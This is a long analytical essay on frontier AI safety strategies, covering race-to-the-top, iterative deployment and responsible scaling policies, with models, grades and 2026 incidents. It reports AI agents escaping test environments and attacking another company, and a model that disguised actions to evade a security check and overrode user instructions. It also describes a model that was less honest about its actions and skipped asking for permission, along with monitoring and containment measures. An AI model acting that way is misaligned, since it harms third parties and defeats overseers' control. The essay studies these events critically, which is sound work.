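Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes an early case for working at the frontier, though it does not use the phrase "race to the top". Anthropic argued that safety research requires frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if such models turn out to be very dangerous, only someone who works with them can produce convincing evidence. It admitted that this could speed up "the deployment of dangerous technologies". To limit this effect, it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it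 trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but did not deploy it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A reader in the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought Anthropic's approach would still accelerate the race, and wanted the company to make slowing it a top priority.

The 2017 plan needed a frontier project far enough ahead to act alone, whereas a race to the top needs a leader close enough to its rivals to influence them, and has a purpose only if they stay in business. Anthropic's essay also says that if safety proves essentially unsolvable, the company would provide evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. That is much closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act. Anthropic was not replying to MIRI, but this is fairly strong evidence that it rejects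 the pivotal act, because the essay leaves the job of stopping others to public institutions even in the case where a pivotal act would seem most necessary.

### Whether anyone pays for safety

The evidence that outsiders reward safety is mixed. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gave examples of his company's commitment to safety. Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thought the delay "had real commercial consequences". It had also funded research into the inner workings of models that had no commercial value for about four years. These examples show that Anthropic accepted costs for safety, but not that the market rewarded it for doing so.

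One large customer has punished a developer for keeping to a safety standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV, adds that the Pentagon then banned the company.

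Dave Karpf, a critic of Anthropic, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the AI race, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. So a company can do more safety work than its rivals and still succeed. But Anthropic's success doesn't show how much its safety work contributed, since customers may simply have preferred its models.

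### A race with no reward for safety

The standard argument for the opposite outcome, a race to the bottom, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

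A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps a team less.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the rival's AI would have been equally likely to work. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

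*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. At that point no team benefits from changing its safety level alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
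|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger *µ*. More teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win when they have many competitors. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

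Surprisingly, information about the teams' skills can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all skills are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the second team allows (its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1). Yudkowsky's demand for a two-year lead rested on the same relation between lead and caution. This also complicates a race to the top, in which developers publish test results to show how careful they are, because those results can also reveal to rivals how capable the developers' models have become.

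But in this model safety is only a disadvantage to a team, and nobody rewards a team for having it. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one reader thought that teams would need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

A small extension shows what a reward would do. Suppose each unit of safety also brings a team an advantage *b*, because it attracts better staff or more customers. The winning score becomes *c* − *s* + *bs*, and when no skills are known the teams settle at

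*s* = *µ*/((1 − *b*)*en*),

again up to a maximum of 1. For five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, a reward of *b* = 0.25 lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 47%. At *b* = 0.5 the risk is 20%, and at *b* = 0.6 it disappears. A race to the top is therefore possible in principle, even if the reward covers only part of what safety costs.

A race to the top works only if each team's reward depends on its safety level. If every team can earn the same reward by publishing a policy, whatever precautions it takes, the reward doesn't change the teams' incentives and they return to the original equilibrium.

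The model also has a single finish line, after which only the safety of the winner's system matters. AI companies have so far sold one system after another, and a bad reputation can lose them the next sale. This favours the race to the top, but the advantage would shrink if companies came to believe that one system would decide everything, because they would then care less about future customers. Amodei now warns that AI is increasingly able to build its own successors, which makes such a belief more likely.

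### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence that rivals copy safety practices is the spread of published safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September of that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more later made the same promise.

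Anthropic was the first to publish a frontier AI safety policy, and the other companies took longer to follow than Amodei suggested when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that they "all followed suit" within a few months. When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, eleven months after Anthropic published its own, there were only three. METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

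It is harder to say why these policies spread. Companies may have copied Anthropic to protect their reputations, but METR was also promoting the policies, and governments had asked for commitments at Seoul. Government pressure still fits the race-to-the-top argument if regulators count among those who reward safety. But then competition alone may not explain the spread, and Anthropic's main contribution was to show that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business.

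The twelve policies also differ in what they contain:

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
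| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

All twelve companies promise some oversight and future updates, but four set no conditions for halting development, and a promise to halt could be the most expensive one to keep. Some of the gaps exist because companies focus on different risks. Cohere, for example, deals more with insecure code and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophes.

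Even companies that share an element may set it at different levels, so a model could cross one company's threshold and remain below another's. In the versions that METR compared, a model reached Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI measured the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only repeated help available elsewhere might not count.

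Some governments have since made such documents compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. This is good evidence for the final step of the argument, because legislators have adopted a practice that companies had already tried.

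But the part of the California law that METR quotes lets developers choose their own thresholds, so at minimum it requires them to have a policy and follow it. This prevents a company from quietly ignoring its own promises, though it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise promising less.

### Copied documents and reduced risk

A framework reduces risk only if its requirements are strict enough, the company follows them and the safeguards work. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, falls far short of this, although it contains six of METR's nine elements, including thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

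The institute's July 2026 index is the latest broad attempt to grade what companies do. Seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The grades run from A to F, and the table shows the overall results alongside those from the previous edition, published in December 2025.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
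|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

If competition were raising safety standards across the industry, we would expect the lowest-scoring companies to be catching up. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The leading companies also scored much better for their frameworks than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling very advanced AI.

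These grades are limited as evidence. Six months is a short period, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers relied on public material and on a survey that four of the companies did not answer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use. The institute is also an advocate in this debate, having hosted the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its index is useful for comparing companies, but not for estimating how likely any of them is to cause a catastrophe.

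Other companies have not published a framework at all. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not kept their Seoul promise nineteen months after the summit: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach, which is to release open models that anyone can download and modify. This reply points to a weakness in the race to the top, because customers who choose a model for the freedom to change it may not reward its maker for restrictions.

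Companies may also copy a leader that loosens its safety policy. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which weakened its earlier commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

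This does not show that the others followed Anthropic. The institute gives no dates for the changes, and OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors' conduct in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision. The companies may have been reacting to the same commercial pressure. Either way, competition did not keep the companies to their earlier promises. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's index that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". The index does not support a claim that strong, because a company can drop a promise to pause without deciding to release a dangerous model.

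Companies have converged on looser rules in another area too. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually abandoned their bans on military use and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did. People disagree about whether this made anyone less safe, but the companies with restrictions moved towards those without them, the opposite of what a race to the top would produce.

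### "Better than rivals" sets no level

By the five tests, the argument is weakest in its aim. The aim is an industry in which companies compete to be safe, and Amodei also wants to prove that a careful company can succeed commercially. Neither goal sets an acceptable level of remaining risk, whereas the 2017 standards had a definite aim.

Without such an aim, there is no basis for deciding how strict precautions should be. A developer is ahead in the race if its precautions are better than those of its rivals, whether the rivals are reckless or already very careful. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 23%. If one developer reduces its risk to 2% and all the others match it, the race to the top has worked perfectly. The combined risk has fallen by more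 than half, but it is still almost 10% a year.

If everyone follows the standard, they cannot all be better than one another, so the standard can at most keep them improving. They will stop when a further precaution costs more than the reward it brings. Nothing ties that point to an acceptable level of risk, so the remaining risk could be far above or far below that level.

The strategy relies first on reputation, and later on law, to make developers comply. Reputation puts little pressure on a developer whose customers do not care about safety, and a country's laws apply only within its borders. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI legislation, so regulation has not yet been enough to produce high marks.

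Evidence against the race to the top would include rivals ignoring the leader's practices for years or the leader abandoning them, but supporters have not named such signs of failure in advance. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that addressing the risks fully "requires even more prudence" than his company had planned for, and proposed that developers limit the pace of progress. He presented this as a way to encourage a race to the top, so he evidently considers the original strategy incomplete but not a failure.

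Defenders of the race to the top can reply that it only has to produce safety practices and show that companies can afford them. Legislators or independent reviewers can then decide how strict the standards should be. This division of labour is reasonable, and it would also explain why a company might accept a modest improvement now if that makes a stronger law possible later.

Governments have shown that they can overrule a developer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. But officials used an export-control directive rather than a published standard for how safe a model must be. Other developers could learn from the order that the government might intervene, but not what they had to do to avoid intervention.

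Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each frontier company, and compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators will find it hard to oppose a company if they depend on it for access and might earn several times as much by joining its staff. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. He also suspects that Anthropic favours rules that match what it already does because they would cost its rivals more.

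His suspicion matters even if Anthropic's motives are good. Companies have already tried the practices that are easiest to put into law, and competition has limited how strict those practices could become. If a legislature makes the leading company's current policy a legal minimum, it will bring the slower companies up to that standard, which is worth doing. But the law will be only as strict as the policy the market happened to produce. To do better, legislators would have to decide how much risk the public should accept, then work out what each developer must do to stay within it.

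## Iterative deployment as a source of safety standards

OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment relies more on experience than on competition. The company uses what goes wrong with one system to guide the safeguards for the next. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted to learn from less powerful versions of the technology first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right".

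OpenAI developed the argument in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. It granted that if AGI did arrive that way, developers could prepare only by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2. But it now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with the first AGI as one of many. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

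OpenAI wrote that it moves forward in small steps instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states". MIRI had reached its 2017 plan by working backward in this way. OpenAI didn't mention MIRI or pivotal acts, but its strategy makes such an act unnecessary because many small corrections replace one decisive intervention. OpenAI's statements about other institutions are better evidence that it rejects the pivotal act than its gradual releases are. In 2023 it wanted major governments to have insight into large training runs and expected developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. In 2025 it added that no single organisation can make AGI safe.

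### The rule behind the argument

The argument works only if four things are true. Real use has to reveal failures that tests miss. Each system has to be only slightly more capable than the one before. People have to be able to limit and repair the damage when a system fails, and what they learn has to remain valid for the next system. If all four are true, a developer can follow the rule of deploying a system only if people could survive its failure and correct it.

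Neither essay states this rule outright, but both make exceptions that fit it. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. In 2025 it added that it might keep a very risky model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had produced.

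The rule seems to conflict with OpenAI's main reason for learning from deployment, which is that nobody can foresee every way a new system will fail. To apply the rule, a developer has to know in advance how bad the worst failure could be. But the developer can sometimes limit the worst case without knowing what would cause it. A laboratory that runs an unfamiliar model on a computer with no outside connection doesn't have to predict what the model will do, as long as the isolation holds. The rule therefore depends heavily on containment.

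A record of successful recoveries is only weak evidence that a developer can recover from every kind of failure. Suppose a developer takes 20 steps, each with a 30% chance of a serious failure, so that it can expect six failures. If it can recover from every kind of failure, it will complete the series. If one failure in ten is irreparable, its chance of completing the series is (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)²⁰, or about 54%. Now suppose the developer has had six failures and recovered from all of them. Even if one failure in ten were irreparable, this would happen 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time, so the record is less than twice as likely for a developer that can recover from everything. The calculation assumes that the share of irreparable failures stays constant, but it probably rises as systems become more capable.

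### Evidence from a model in internal use

The best support for learning by use comes from a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Employees used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. In one case, it left its restricted environment to publish a result outside the company, against its user's instructions. In another, it disguised its actions to get past a security check.

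OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

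This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, although it comes from the company's own account. It doesn't show that a developer has to release a model to the public to learn from it. OpenAI originally argued that gradual release lets developers learn about the system and gives society time to adapt. Internal use serves only the first purpose, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

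OpenAI also could not completely undo the failure. It quickly withdrew the published result, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen and used it. That result was harmless, but if a model had published something that helps people make weapons, the same short delay could have caused serious harm.

### How small the steps are

In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a researcher complained that OpenAI's claims about pace were confusing and asked what the company meant by "continuous" progress. The question matters because continuous progress can still be very fast. A developer needs enough time between systems to discover how the current one fails, so even small steps in capability may come too quickly.

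OpenAI's expectations raise this problem. It wrote in 2023 that an AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that the final stages would probably be quick even if the transition started slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and AI agents had needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. But OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Experiments would then speed up, even if people could not investigate failures any faster.

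### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main objection is that developers eventually lose the chance to learn from failure. He argued in 2022 that an unaligned system above some level of capability would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but in his view they must get alignment right on their "first critical try" at operating a system above that level. He attributed most of the danger to the lack of second attempts, because he thought that people with unlimited attempts would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

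He also doubted that lessons from weak systems would carry over to stronger ones. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, such as behaving well under observation to deceive its developers. A problem that developers correct at one level of capability can return at the next. They also cannot train away lethal behaviour by letting it happen and penalising it, because the first instance would kill them.

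Defenders of gradual progress can reply that if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers will see mild forms of dangerous behaviour before such behaviour can kill anyone, and will have tried their methods on a nearly as capable system before the critical try. OpenAI's models have evaded controls and exceeded their instructions without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this. He thought developers could try to produce later problems early, but he expected this to be hard because they would have to foresee all the important ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

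Even if each step is very small, some system will be the first whose failure people could not survive. Gradual progress can improve the chance of getting that system right, but developers won't get a second attempt if it fails. How much gradual progress helps depends on whether behaviour changes smoothly with capability, which developers can't establish from a run of well-behaved models. Experiments on weaker systems can only partly settle this question, because they don't test the case people disagree about. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

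People can accept this danger without accepting Yudkowsky's remedy. Christiano, who argued against the need for a single pivotal act, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on September 9, 2026, and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. On joining, he warned that the rapid acceleration of AI carries a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

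### Failures before release

OpenAI's 2023 essay treated releasing a system as the risky step. By 2026, OpenAI's most serious incidents were happening earlier, while it trained and tested its models.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, and METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, the same day it published its account of how iterative deployment had worked with the long-running model.

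Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring for internal use of one model, but it seems not to have applied the same lesson to its tests.

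OpenAI's written policies also did not clearly require it to restrict the July test. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The framework requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the next threshold, Critical, and OpenAI did not place any model at that level for cybersecurity until September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those in internal use.

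OpenAI tightened its controls in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes the company as writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Under a new rule, the process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive. OpenAI also paused some training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold until August 28. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was "a good time to slow down".

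On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber abilities, and two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This decision fits the implied rule well, because OpenAI withheld the abilities whose misuse would be hardest to reverse. But restricting customers' access does not stop a model from misbehaving during training.

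On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier launches, described an incident after the Hugging Face attack in which monitoring raised an alarm but the system did not shut the model down. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of his account, a person stopped the run two and a half hours after the alarm, which means the 30-minute rule failed if it already applied to that run.

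Eight days after the chatbot incident, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it also tended to push ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The newer model was worse aligned than its predecessor, which is evidence against assuming that lessons carry over from one model to the next. But testing revealed the decline before release, so OpenAI could hold the model back without waiting for customers to find the problem.

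### Did the method work in 2026?

Supporters can point out that small failures led OpenAI to become more careful, as iterative deployment is meant to do. None of the known incidents caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI gave up training time and a product. By November it had also changed its practices, making each change in response to something that had gone wrong earlier in the year. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI wrote that it now regards training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach. It monitors these models in most settings and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment, so that staff can find weaknesses first.

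Robinson thinks the approach itself is at fault. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, arguing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). He adds that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single reactor meltdown (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). Robinson helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, so he is well informed, but he is also a critic explaining why he left.

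Another possibility is that the method is sound and OpenAI carried it out badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very poor security and careless training practices. He added that other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their AI systems escaped test environments and attacked other computers, so OpenAI's failings cannot be the whole explanation.

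The events before July count most heavily against OpenAI. Iterative deployment relies on people acting on early signs of trouble, and the two employees had already given one. Executives went ahead because of release dates, and the company slowed down only after its agents had attacked another firm. By contrast, it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. That is progress, but OpenAI decided while the whole industry was watching. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) quotes Jain describing the standard for release as an "extremely high bar", but outsiders cannot tell from this which results would have been good enough.

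OpenAI had already called in 2023 for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release, or withdraw one from use. The critics' complaint that no stopping rule existed is fair for the tests that went wrong in July, but too broad as a general claim, given the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Safety cases before training

On September 28, OpenAI proposed a way to make more of these decisions in advance. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system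 is acceptably safe in a given setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries.

The proposal would shift the burden of proof to the team that wants to proceed, which would have to justify doing so with a safety case. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 essay tipped it towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

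Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another Wallstreetcn article, describes the procedure. The team must explain how it will discourage misbehaviour in training, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case.

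These rules would have made the employees' warning about monitoring a formal part of the decision. They might still not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI described a broader process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

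A safety case also needs a standard of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Evidence about a new model will come partly from older ones, so the argument still depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz thought that fully adopting them would be a great improvement but might not be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an AI's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when safeguards stop it, so that the company would respond to warnings as well as to damage.

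Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal at the end of November, calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, beginning with evidence that people can monitor the model.

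This would turn the vague idea of a small step into something developers could check, if they had a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the improvement that models gain from reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

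### The rule under the five tests

The implied rule has a clearer aim than a race to the top, because it is meant to prevent any failure from which people cannot recover. It is also derived from OpenAI's explanation of how much caution a sudden jump to AGI would call for and why gradual progress changes the answer, so anyone who doubts that progress is gradual can see which conclusion to revise. The derivation doesn't yet extend to particular safeguards. For instance, thirty minutes to check an alert is enough only if an agent can do nothing irreparable in that time.

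Adding up the risk over all developers makes the rule harder to satisfy. In the earlier example of 20 steps, each with a 30% chance of failure, suppose that only one failure in a hundred is irreparable. A single developer then has about a 94% chance of completing the series. If five developers each do the same independently, the chance that none of them has an irreparable failure drops to about 74% (0.997¹⁰⁰). They could improve these odds by learning from one another's mistakes, but only if they share enough information.

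OpenAI's record on sharing is mixed. It published accounts of several incidents and let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assess its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers over contacts with an outsider, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

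The rule does not cover what a careful developer should do about a careless one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause about competitors' conduct, and OpenAI's leaders now want common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

It is also unclear what would persuade OpenAI that iterative deployment had failed. In July the company treated its long-running model's misbehaviour as support for the method, because it had found and corrected the problems. On that reasoning, any failure that people survive can count as a success. OpenAI could avoid this by deciding in advance which failures would show that it was moving too fast. Harm to outsiders would be a reasonable choice, as would a control that fails when a model tests it. By either measure, OpenAI should have slowed down in 2026,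 even if it had recovered from every incident.

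## Responsible scaling with fixed risk thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer can learn that it needs stronger safeguards before a failure occurs. The general design comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Anthropic had published its own policy a week before, with METR's advice. METR credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano.

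### From threshold to pause

The design is a set of conditional promises. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards. One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon.

1. The developer names the ability in advance. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests its models for that ability, often enough to catch warning signs before a model crosses the threshold.
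3. It specifies the safeguards that would contain the danger. Here, users must be unable to get the model's help with weapons, and thieves must be unable to steal its weights and strip out the restrictions.
4. If a safeguard is missing, the developer stops. Without the first, it cannot deploy the model, even to its own staff. Without the second, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no further models with that ability until its security has improved.

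Some abilities would require safeguards that nobody knows how to build. METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely if its AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of an AI that could.

METR hoped responsible scaling would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would halt only if tests found something dangerous. METR acknowledged that the approach depended on accurate tests and that the science of testing was very new.

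### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

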